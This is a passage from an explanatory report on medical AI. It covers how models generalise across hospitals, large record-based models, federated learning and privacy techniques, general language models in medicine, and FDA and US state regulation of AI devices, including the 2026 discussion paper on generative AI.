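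Combining the data may still have helped a little. In Indiana, the joint network scored 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained at a single institution. But Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the difference could be due to chance.

Recent external validation results range from a near-collapse in performance to almost no loss. In the table below, the eye disease figures come from *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, and the diabetes figures come from *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026). The CT and MRI results come from *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of studies published from 2022 to 2025. The remaining figures come from another review, *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*.

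| What the model detects or predicts | AUC on data like the training data | AUC on outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease that needs a specialist, from photographs | 0.984 | 0.795 |
| Parkinson's disease, from voice recordings | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Type 2 diabetes, from risk factors | 0.794 | 0.717 |
| Prostate cancer, from MRI | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Covid-19, influenza or neither, from chest CT | 0.91 | 0.90 |

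The eye disease model did worse than its AUC suggests. At its original threshold, its sensitivity fell from 92.7% to 35.0%, so it missed nearly two in three patients who needed a specialist. Recalibrating it with labelled photographs from the new collection recovered only part of the loss.

The diabetes result is harder to blame on the model, because laboratory tests had confirmed the disease in the training data, while the outside data came from an American survey that relied on people's own reports. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) raises a similar doubt about outside tests in general. Its model made larger errors on outside patients the less they resembled the training patients. A poor result may therefore mean that a hospital treats different people, and the model may still work on the kind of patient it was built for. The hospital would have a model that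 does badly on its patients, but the developer could learn from the result which kinds of patients are missing from the training data.

Many developers never test how well their models work on data from other sources. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies included external validation, and the reviewers suspect that teams with stronger models were more likely to attempt it.

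Newer and larger models still learn shortcuts. Laboratories stain and scan tissue slides differently, and *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found strong traces of the medical centre in all ten foundation models tested (large models trained on broad data that developers then adapt to particular tasks). When the models misclassified a cancer, they tended to confuse it with other cancers from the same centre. Developers can reduce the problem with further training, which in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) made every model tested less sensitive to the centre, with little loss of accuracy in telling tissue types apart.

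### What Epic gained from 118 million patients

The obvious remedy for narrow data is a lot of broad data, and the largest test of this so far used Epic's Cosmos database. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained models called Comet on the records of 118 million adults, containing 115 billion medical events. Each record became a sequence of diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and procedures, with the gaps in time between them. Comet learned to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. To estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital within 30 days, it generates many possible futures and counts the ones that include a return. If 9 futures out of 60 do, the estimated risk is 15%.

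Waxler and colleagues built three versions, with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Predictions generally improved with size. The researchers also worked out how best to divide a given amount of computing power, *C*, between a larger model and more training data. The best model size grew in proportion to *C*^0.520 and the best amount of data to *C*^0.512. With ten times the computing power, the best model would be about three times as large and trained on about three times as much data.

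On most of 78 tasks, the largest version matched or beat models built for a single purpose. Its AUC for predicting 30-day readmission was 0.770, against 0.717 for the best specialised model. It did worse than specialised models at predicting heart attacks, strokes and other diagnoses in people treated for high cholesterol, and the researchers could not explain why.

These results show the value of scale more clearly than the value of pooling. The test patients were a random tenth of the same population, so the models had no external validation on patients from other health systems. The experiments varied the size of the models and the amount of data they processed, but not the number of hospitals that supplied it, so they don't show how much worse a model trained at five large hospitals would have been.

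Epic has since renamed the models Curiosity. The newest version has 4.3 billion parameters and covers children as well as adults, and Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, report a readmission AUC of 0.799, up from 0.772 for its predecessor. They also found that the best ratio of training data to model size was about 75 tokens (the units into which the software divides a record) per parameter. The earlier estimate was about 1,000. They credit better training methods, which suggests that the first study overstated how much data a model of a given size needs. (The new model also used 2.2 times as much computation and richer records, so it is unclear which change improved the predictions.)

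The stroke company could not buy this data because, according to Epic's *About Cosmos*, it is not for sale, and direct access is limited to people affiliated with, and approved by, a participating organisation. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that twenty healthcare organisations are validating Curiosity and that Epic plans to build it into its EHR in March 2027 for organisations that contribute records. The models also contain no scans, so they would do little to help find a blocked artery.

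A much smaller collection can produce a model that transfers well. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), Shmatko, Jung and colleagues trained a model called Delphi-2M on data from about 400,000 UK Biobank volunteers, roughly one for every 300 patients in the Comet data. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. When the researchers applied it unchanged to 1.9 million Danes, its average AUC was 0.67, against 0.69 in a comparable British test. But the way UK Biobank gathers data also affected its predictions. Hospital records were missing for some participants, and the model predicted blood poisoning at eight times the rate in people who had any other hospital record. Some of that difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but some only reflects whose records were available.

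### Federated learning

Federated learning trains one model across several institutions that keep their records at home. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed the standard method, federated averaging, at Google for use on mobile phones. In a hospital network, a coordinator sends every hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains it on its own records for a while and sends back the adjusted parameters. The coordinator averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and sends out the result for another round. For *K* hospitals, each new parameter is

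*w* = (*n*₁/*n*) × *w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*) × *w*₂ + ⋯ + (*n*_K/*n*) × *w*_K

where *w*₁ is the first hospital's value for the parameter, *n*₁ is its number of records, and *n* is the total number of records. Suppose three hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, and training gives them values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The shared value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44.

The shared model's value is far from the 0.2 that the smallest hospital got from its own records. That may be an improvement, because an estimate from 1,000 records can easily be wrong. But if the hospital's patients differ from those elsewhere, the shared model could serve them worse than a local one. Newer methods therefore let each hospital keep a version partly fitted to its own patients.

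In the best-known medical trial, EXAM, 20 institutions around the world trained a model early in the Covid-19 pandemic to predict how much oxygen patients would need (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021, *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*). Its average AUC was above 0.92, about 16% better than the average for models trained at one institution. A later project on brain tumours, FeTS, involved 71 institutions and 6,314 patients with glioblastoma, a cancer so uncommon that few hospitals could have collected enough scans alone.

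Small hospitals seem to gain the most from federated learning. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, compared federated and local models for 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federation raised the average AUC by about 0.06 for a neural network but by only 0.002 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Most of the substantial gains were at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. This is a problem for anyone organising a network, because the large hospitals whose records would help most have the least to gain by joining.

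### What the updates reveal

Hospitals that share model updates instead of records can still reveal private information. If a model has a parameter that changes only when the training data includes a certain rare disease, a hospital's update can reveal that it has a patient with that disease. Researchers have reconstructed recognisable training images from updates, though this is easiest when an update reflects only a few images.

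Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the coordinator. In the example above, the three hospitals' weighted contributions are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.30. Each pair of hospitals first agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. If the first and second hospitals agree on 5, the first and third on 2, and the second and third on 7, they send:

- first hospital: 0.02 + 5 + 2 = 7.02
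- second hospital: 0.12 − 5 + 7 = 2.12
- third hospital: 0.30 − 2 − 7 = −8.70

The coordinator learns little from any one of these numbers, but they still add up to 0.44. Real systems use much larger random numbers and a form of arithmetic that hides the contributions completely. The method barely reduces accuracy, but it requires more communication and makes errors harder to catch, because the coordinator cannot see when one hospital has sent nonsense. It also does not protect against someone who studies the finished model.

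Differential privacy addresses that last risk by adding random noise. A method satisfies it if changing any one patient's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the number of patients. Suppose a hospital publishes the complication rate among 50 people with a rare disease. Changing one person's record can shift the rate by 2 percentage points, and with ε = 1 the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If the true rate is 3%, the published figure is nearly useless. With 5,000 patients the noise shrinks to about 0.03 points, which hardly matters. Training a model is harder than publishing one rate because it releases many parameters over many rounds, and each release weakens the protection. Developers must then accept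 more noise or a larger ε, and patients with rare conditions are likely to get the worst predictions.

### Real deployments still need contracts

Most studies of federated learning in medicine have been experiments on data that researchers already had. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 5% of studies involve real-world deployment. Of the 89 methods the team reviewed, 87 had no way to verify the identity of the computers taking part.

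They also point out that hospitals still need legal permission. Running an unapproved calculation on patients' records is unauthorised processing even if the records never move. If one hospital's ethics approval expires halfway through a study and its computer keeps training, the whole study may become invalid.

Zhang and colleagues wrote software that checks such conditions before each step, refuses to proceed if any fails, and keeps a signed log. They installed it at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. The institutions still needed approval for each study, and such research usually also requires data sharing agreements. The installation showed that the controls worked across borders, but the evidence on accuracy came from a simulation in which the researchers divided 54,446 blood samples among 25 centres, as if the centres could not share them.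 The resulting predictions were about as good as those from pooled data.

*Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (2026) describes a live project between a British blood service and a Dutch hospital. An existing foundation model at each site turned blood test data into a compact numerical summary, and the partners trained only a small classifier together. This reduced the traffic between them and the computing power each needed. According to the project's researchers, neither institution could have taken part without controls it could audit afterwards.

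Federated learning therefore removes the need to hand over records, which matters where the law forbids sharing them or rivals refuse to, but most of the other work remains. Hospitals must still agree on a purpose, sign contracts and convert their creatinine results to the same unit.

It is often simpler to send out a finished model and let each hospital adjust it. *nnFoundation* (2026) describes a family of models for three-dimensional scans that outside partners trained further and tested on their own images, without sharing them. The partners got better results than by training from scratch, especially when they had few images. The approach can also work for coded records. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), more than 20% of medical codes did not match between two health systems, but once researchers had aligned the codes, the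 model needed only a handful of local examples to predict new diagnoses well. This may be the most practical route for the stroke company, if somebody has already trained a suitable model on a large collection of scans.

### Secure research environments and synthetic data

Researchers can take only their results out of a secure research environment. NHS England trained Foresight in one, and others are planned for the European Health Data Space. Someone still has to gather the records, so this is pooling under supervision, and people can object to it for the same reasons, as they did with Foresight.

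These environments were designed mainly for statistics. An official can check that a table of average ages identifies nobody before releasing it, but nobody can check a model's billion parameters by reading them, and a model can memorise unusual records. Keeping the model inside the environment is safer, but then no hospital can use it for patients elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues note that the usual restrictions on installing software and connecting to outside networks also hinder federated learning.

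Synthetic data consists of artificial patients whose records follow the same statistical patterns as real ones. Shmatko and colleagues used Delphi-2M to generate such records and trained a second model only on them. When they tested it on real people, its average AUC was 0.74, about three percentage points below Delphi-2M's. The artificial histories were no more similar to the training records than other real people's histories were, which is some evidence that Delphi-2M had not copied anyone's record.

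Synthetic images can also make up for a lack of variety in training data. The radiology review describes a multiple sclerosis model whose AUC on external brain scans was 0.836 without synthetic training images and 0.933 with them.

But a developer needs real records to build the generator, and the artificial patients will reproduce its mistakes. Delphi-2M's exaggerated link between hospital records and blood poisoning would presumably pass into any data it generates. Rare diseases are harder still. A generator trained on only three patients with a condition can either copy them closely, which threatens their privacy, or blend them into cases no doctor would recognise. And a hospital would still want the final model tested on real patients.

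### Do general language models make hospital records less important?

General language models learn mostly from books, websites and other text, and many are now good at medicine. If a model can learn medicine this way, developers may no longer need millions of patient records.

The case for building medical AI without pooled records is strongest for text. In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by 262 physicians. Its GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 32%, and its o3 scored 60% a year later. Models have improved much since then. To build a tool that explains a diagnosis, summarises a long record or drafts a letter, a developer may need hospital data only to check the results.

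General models also make the remaining records easier to use. In 2018 Zech and colleagues labelled 405 radiology reports by hand to train software that could label the rest. A general model can now do this labelling from written instructions. In *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026), researchers used a language model to convert records in different languages and formats into English text, so they didn't have to match every field by hand.

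The evidence on predicting patients' risks is mixed. *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction* (2025) cites research in which fairly small general models often matched or beat specialised ones when given records rewritten as text. Yet *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (2025) found that much simpler methods, which count how often each diagnosis or drug appears in a record, were competitive with language models.

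The gap between models trained on hospital records and general models appears to depend on what the model has to predict. *EHR-R1* (2025) trained a language model on hospital records and compared it with general ones. Its model had an AUC of 0.98 for predicting death in hospital, compared with 0.90 for a leading open general model. For predicting a return to the emergency department within three days, it scored 0.90, compared with 0.55 for a general model of the same size, which is barely better than guessing. The general models date from 2025, and the best current ones would probably do better.

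Still, returns should be harder than deaths to predict from general knowledge. A patient's risk of dying depends mostly on the illness, which textbooks describe, but the chance of coming back also depends on local arrangements, such as how soon a family doctor can see them. Suppose patients with identical records return 8% of the time at one hospital and 16% at another, because only the first has nurses who visit people at home. No model, however capable, could infer that difference from a single patient's records. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) found the same pattern when researchers moved models from Taiwan to the United States. Predictions of heart attack and pancreatic cancer transferred well, but predictions of readmission and admission to intensive care seemed to depend more on local practice.

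General models are catching up quickly on medical images. On Radiology's Last Exam, a 2025 test of 50 difficult cases, specialists got 83% right, trainees 45% and OpenAI's GPT-5 30%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51% within months. But a hospital that wants to know whether software works on its own scanner still needs scans from that scanner. A general model may recognise a rare disease from published case reports, but estimating how the disease progresses, or finding its early signs on a scan, takes data from many patients, who are usually scattered across many hospitals.

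Every hospital also needs some of its own records to check that a model still works. Suppose the stroke software's sensitivity drops from 90% to 80% after a hospital replaces its scanner. At a hospital with 80 blocked arteries a year, the expected number of misses rises from 8 to 16. If sensitivity were still 90%, 16 or more misses would occur by chance in less than one year in a hundred. At a hospital with 20 blocked arteries a year, the expected number rises from 2 to 4, and four or more misses would occur by chance in about one year in eight. The smaller hospital could wait several years to be sure, or it could compare results with other hospitals that have the same scanner. They would only need to exchange their counts of strokes found and missed, not patient records.

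## What must a medical AI product prove in the United States?

The stroke company needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell its software in the United States. The FDA will want evidence that the software finds blocked arteries reliably, but it probably won't ask whether patients recover better as a result. Many other medical AI products need no authorisation, including most ambient scribes and the general chatbots that patients consult about their symptoms.

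### When software counts as a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA infers this intended use largely from the maker's claims, so two products built on the same language model can have different legal status. An app sold for diagnosing rashes is a device, but a general chatbot that will discuss a rash if asked usually isn't.

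The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition, such as programs for billing and scheduling. It also exempted clinical decision support that meets all four of these criteria:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
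3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient or carer.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

For example, a program is exempt if it finds in the EHR that a patient has high blood pressure and kidney disease, then shows the doctor three suitable drugs, the guideline that recommends them and the test results it used. It would lose its exemption if the company sold it to patients. The stroke software is not exempt because it analyses images. It would probably fail the fourth criterion too, since a doctor with a stroke patient has little time to check its reasoning.

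In its 2022 guidance the FDA read the third criterion narrowly, so software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. Developers complained that this forced them to add worse answers to a correct one. When the FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, it said it would not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such a product is still legally a device, so its maker depends on the FDA keeping this policy.

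The fourth criterion is awkward for generative AI because a language model can write a convincing explanation that does not describe how it arrived at its answer. A doctor can still check the guideline the model cites, but only with enough time and enough knowledge to notice what is missing.

### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI devices that need its authorisation take one of three routes. The fees below are the standard rates for fiscal year 2026, and small companies pay less. The review targets exclude time the FDA spends waiting for the company to answer questions.

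| Route | For which products | What the company must show | Fee | Review target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk products that resemble one already on the market | The product is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one | $26,067 | 90 days |
| De Novo | Low- or moderate-risk products with no such predecessor | General rules, plus any special ones for this type of product, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | $173,782 | 150 days |
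| Premarket approval | High-risk products | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance that this product is safe and effective | $579,272 | 180 days, or 320 if outside advisers meet |

Viz.ai took the De Novo route with its stroke software in 2018. It submitted a study comparing the software with two specialists on 300 brain scans, and evidence that the software alerted a stroke specialist sooner than usual care did. Viz.ai did not have to show that patients recovered better. The authorisation created a new category of device with its own testing requirements, so the hypothetical stroke company could now use the 510(k) route and name Viz.ai's product as the predecessor. It would mainly have to show similar accuracy on a set of labelled scans.

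The 510(k) route is cheap and fairly quick, but a device can qualify as equivalent to a product that nobody has shown to help patients. More than 96% of AI-enabled devices come through this route, according to comments the American Hospital Association (AHA) sent to the FDA, as reported by 24x7, a magazine about hospital equipment. The AHA complains that the route limits how many uses a company can seek clearance for at a time. This limit matters more as models become more general. If one model can recognise 30 conditions on a chest scan, its maker may need several applications to sell it for all of them.

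### Updating a model after authorisation

A company that significantly changes a device normally has to apply again. This rule suits a hip implant better than an AI model that its developers could improve every month. A predetermined change control plan lets the company get approval for certain future changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the company will make and test them, and their likely risks.

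For example, the stroke company might plan to retrain its model whenever hospitals adopt a new type of scanner. Its plan could require a test on 1,000 scans not used to develop the model, and allow release only if sensitivity and specificity are both at least 90%. If the new version scores 91% and 92%, the company can release it without another application. If sensitivity is 87%, the old version stays in use. The company could not use the plan to add a feature that detects bleeding, because that is a new intended use.

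The FDA began accepting such plans as early as 2020, years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The plans work best when the company controls the model and can predict how it will change. A company that builds on OpenAI's or Google's model may not know what the next version will be like.

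### How much evidence authorised devices have

Authorised AI devices often have little published clinical evidence. Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, examined 521 authorisations and found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%). Only 22 devices had been tested in a randomised trial, which assigns patients or clinicians by chance to use the device or not. Some companies may have given the FDA unpublished data, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the device cannot see those data.

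According to Medical Device Network (2025), the FDA has observed that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on past records or fixed test sets, which are not designed to predict how a product will behave in a working hospital. As the pneumonia models showed, a product can do well on such a test by learning to recognise which hospital the data came from.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined recalls among 950 authorised devices. Sixty devices (about 6%) had been recalled, some repeatedly, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Most of the recalled products had no reported clinical trial, but neither did most products that were never recalled, so this is weak evidence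 that the lack of a trial makes a recall more likely.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. Many involve only a software fix, and the product stays on the market. A company also has to notice a fault before it can issue a recall, and a missed stroke looks the same whether the software was defective or the case was difficult. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be worse, or may just have more users to find the faults.

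### Generative AI and the FDA's discussion paper

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. Some are on the way. The FDA has given "breakthrough" status, which brings closer contact with its reviewers but is not an authorisation, to products that interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report. In early November the agency was still planning its policy on generative devices, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

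A medical chatbot is harder to test than the stroke software, which accepts one kind of scan and returns one kind of answer. A chatbot accepts anything a patient can type and may answer the same question differently the next day. The FDA acknowledged in a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026 that the range of inputs and outputs might be too large to test in the usual way (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency asks 26 questions in the paper and sets no rules.

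The FDA proposes to judge risk on two axes. One is how much the software does by itself. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) sets out the four levels of this axis. The third example below is hypothetical.

| What the software does | Example |
|---|---|
| Informs without directing | Gives a risk score for a future heart attack |
| Informs and directs | Strongly advises a patient to seek emergency care |
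| Acts under a professional's supervision | Prepares a prescription that takes effect once a doctor approves it |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection |

The second axis is how much harm a wrong output would cause. Even with the same supervision, software that prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would carry less risk than software that ordered clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, because clot-dissolving drugs can cause fatal bleeding.

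A chatbot can move along the first axis during a conversation, starting with an explanation of what causes chest pain and ending by telling the patient to stay at home. For this reason, the FDA is considering testing whole conversations. It also doubts that adding "talk to your doctor" makes advice less directive, and it asks whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals because patients are less able to spot mistakes.

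### Testing software like a doctor

The FDA's proposed testing before release is modelled on how doctors qualify. The first stage, which resembles a board exam, would cover clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication, and whether the product works across different populations, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The second stage, clinical confirmation, resembles supervised practice. A company might run the product on past patients' data, or in a live clinic where nobody acts on its output (a "shadow deployment"). The riskiest products might need a randomised trial. The test would apply to the finished product, not to the language model inside it.

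How well a product must perform is unsettled. The FDA suggests comparing it with a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician in practice. If the median family doctor correctly identifies 70% of suspicious moles and a panel of specialists 90%, a product that identifies 80% meets only the lower standard. That standard might be right for a patient who has no access to a specialist.

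Exams also have trouble detecting rare, dangerous errors. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. A test of 300 conversations would miss the problem about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 conversations without a dangerous answer. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), who advises device companies on regulation, expects sample sizes and statistical analysis to be the main challenge. She also points out that the paper does not explain how a company should set its acceptance criteria, which she thinks should come first.

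### Monitoring after release

The FDA therefore asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The company might repeat the original tests at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and check whether performance declines as the patients or the underlying model change.

Monitoring would find errors that no exam could, but only after patients had been exposed to them. If the same chatbot had 10,000 conversations a day, it would give dangerous advice about ten times a day. Clinicians who reviewed a random 1% of conversations would find one such case every ten days on average. By the time they had found three, about 300 patients would have received dangerous advice. Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious the harm is and on what those patients would have done without the chatbot.

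The FDA has suggested this sort of trade before, in guidance on other devices, but Lenz says that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to go through with it.

Many companies will build on another developer's model, and that developer may not want to reveal how it works. The FDA suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the developer gives the agency confidential information that device companies can refer to in their applications. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this with drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can show the FDA its formula without showing the drug company. A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device company would still have to prove its own product safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes. The device company also could not use the file to stop the developer from changing the model.

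Covington's lawyers point out that the paper does not explain which generative products count as devices, how the two axes relate to Classes I to III, or how much evidence each level of risk would require. The FDA's page on the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, adds that the paper does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper also does not change the exemption for decision support, although it uses similar ideas about whether a user can check the output.

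### What the commenters want

More than 500 comments gave widely differing advice (RAPS's *GenAI*, from a society for regulatory professionals). The most detailed objections from business came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business federation. It likes the two axes as a way to decide how much evidence a product needs, but does not want them to become an unofficial new classification system. It asks for worked examples so that two reviewers would place the same product in the same position, and warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products to suit the boundaries rather than the risks. It also prefers tests of specific tasks to a general finding of "competency", which might suggest that software has a doctor's all-round ability.

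The Chamber also argues that software should not count as riskier merely because patients use it. An app that prepares questions for next month's appointment is indeed less dangerous than one that recommends changing a dose tonight. But the FDA's concern is reasonable too, since nobody with medical training checks the second app's advice before the patient acts on it. A rule based on who could catch a mistake before it did harm would address both concerns.

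Doctors and hospitals worry most about who will be responsible. Provider groups want the FDA to hold developers accountable for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, has called for oversight in proportion to risk (AMA). Developers know their models best, but only the hospital can see whether its staff are using a product as intended or whether a new scanner has impaired the product's performance.

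Patients tend to want stricter oversight than companies do. When the FDA earlier asked about monitoring AI devices in use, patients called for stronger reporting after release, while device companies asked the agency to rely on its existing rules, Healthcare Dive reported. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not their makers market them for health.

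Manufacturers want different things from the FDA. In the previous round of this debate, AdvaMed, the device makers' main lobby group, argued that the agency already had enough power over generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). The head of Aidoc, which is developing one of the "breakthrough" X-ray products, calls specific guidance helpful but not critical. The head of UpDoc, whose software follows up with patients between visits, fears a patchwork of rules if the FDA does not lead.

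Academic medical centres, which are large teaching hospitals, often build their own AI models. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create a separate framework that regulates these models, but not as commercial devices. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients avoids some of the problems of moving a model between hospitals, and it can correct mistakes quickly. But it would be judging its own work, and the plan would do little for small rural hospitals without data scientists.

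### TEMPO: reaching patients before authorisation

The FDA is already testing a version of the trade-off between evidence before and after release. In December 2025 it announced TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a pilot that lets selected companies supply digital devices to patients before authorisation. The devices must support outpatient care under a clinician's supervision for one of four groups of conditions: early risk factors such as high blood pressure; established diabetes, heart disease or kidney disease; chronic muscle and joint pain; and depression or anxiety. They must not have the potential to pose a serious risk. The FDA expected to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each group, as Alston & Bird's *The Opportunity of TEMPO and ACCESS for Digital Health Device Manufacturers* (2026) explains.

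A company can offer its unauthorised device only through a scheme called ACCESS. Under this scheme, Medicare, the federal insurer for older and disabled people, bases part of its payment on results. In return, the company collects data on how patients do, reports harms, and eventually applies for authorisation through the normal process. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone.

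The case for TEMPO is that it tests products on the patients and in the clinics they are meant for, and pays companies while they gather the evidence. A small company could otherwise run out of money before it had enough data to apply. Restricting TEMPO to lower-risk devices and supervised care also limits the harm.

The case against the TEMPO pilot is that patients receive a product before the FDA has judged whether it works. The agency may also waive some of the usual research rules on informed consent and ethics review. The data could also be hard to interpret. A woman whose blood pressure averages 145 may join on a day when it reads 155, and her next reading will probably be lower with or without the product. Depression often improves with time too. Unless the companies compare their patients with similar people who did not use the product, the pilot could fail to show whether the products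 help.

### Rules outside the FDA

The health department also regulates AI through EHR software. A rule that took effect in January 2025 required makers of certified EHRs to give hospitals 31 pieces of information about each predictive model they supplied, such as its intended use, its training data and any external validation. The rule set no minimum standard of accuracy, and a hospital could still use a sepsis model after learning that nobody had tested it elsewhere. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on software makers. Removing them would weaken one of the few checks on models that the FDA never reviews.

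States have mostly legislated on how organisations use AI, because the FDA's authority covers products and not the practice of medicine:

- California requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. It also forbids health insurers to deny care as medically unnecessary on the decision of an algorithm alone.
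- Texas requires health providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care.
- Illinois prohibited AI from providing psychotherapy in August 2025, though therapists there may still use it for administrative work.

A product can therefore satisfy one authority and not another. TEMPO spares Limbic from the FDA's premarket requirements, but ACCESS participants must still obey state law, and an AI voice agent that delivers therapy may conflict with the law in Illinois.

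### Does regulation delay products or steer companies away?

The FDA does not seem to be much of a bottleneck for conventional AI devices. The number it has authorized rose from 1,250 to more than 1,500 in about a year. Nearly all of them used the cheapest of the three routes, which has a review target of 90 days. Preparing the evidence takes longer than the review and costs more than the fee, but a responsible company would have to do much of that testing anyway.

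New kinds of product probably face a delay. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, studied high-risk medical devices and found that the first product of a new type spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in the approval process than those that followed it. Technical novelty explained little of the gap, but approval was faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines. The study predates generative AI and covers the most demanding approval route, so the delay may not be the same size for AI products.

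Companies say that they are avoiding the FDA. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative products are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature that gives users personalised wellness advice, and said that it needed no application to the FDA. The growth of AI in documentation and billing is also consistent with companies avoiding the agency.

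But companies would have reason to build scribes and billing tools even if the FDA did not exist. Hospitals can see what these products save or earn them, and a billing error is less dangerous than a diagnostic one. The absence of authorised generative devices isn't conclusive either, because the FDA does not publish the applications it has rejected or is still reviewing. There is no register of exempt products, so it is hard to count the companies that changed their plans when the FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026.

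If Stern's result applies to generative AI, clear guidance would speed up the first products more than weaker standards of evidence would. Covington's lawyers think formal policy on generative AI could be months or years away, noting that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later. Until then, the first company to apply will have to work out with the FDA what counts as enough evidence, and its competitors will benefit from the answer.

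## Have European and British rules kept medical AI from patients?

The main requirements of the EU's AI Act, which has a reputation for keeping medical AI out of Europe, will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. If European rules are keeping products from patients today, the more likely causes are the older Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021, and companies' fears about what the AI Act will require. The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, which has its own device law.

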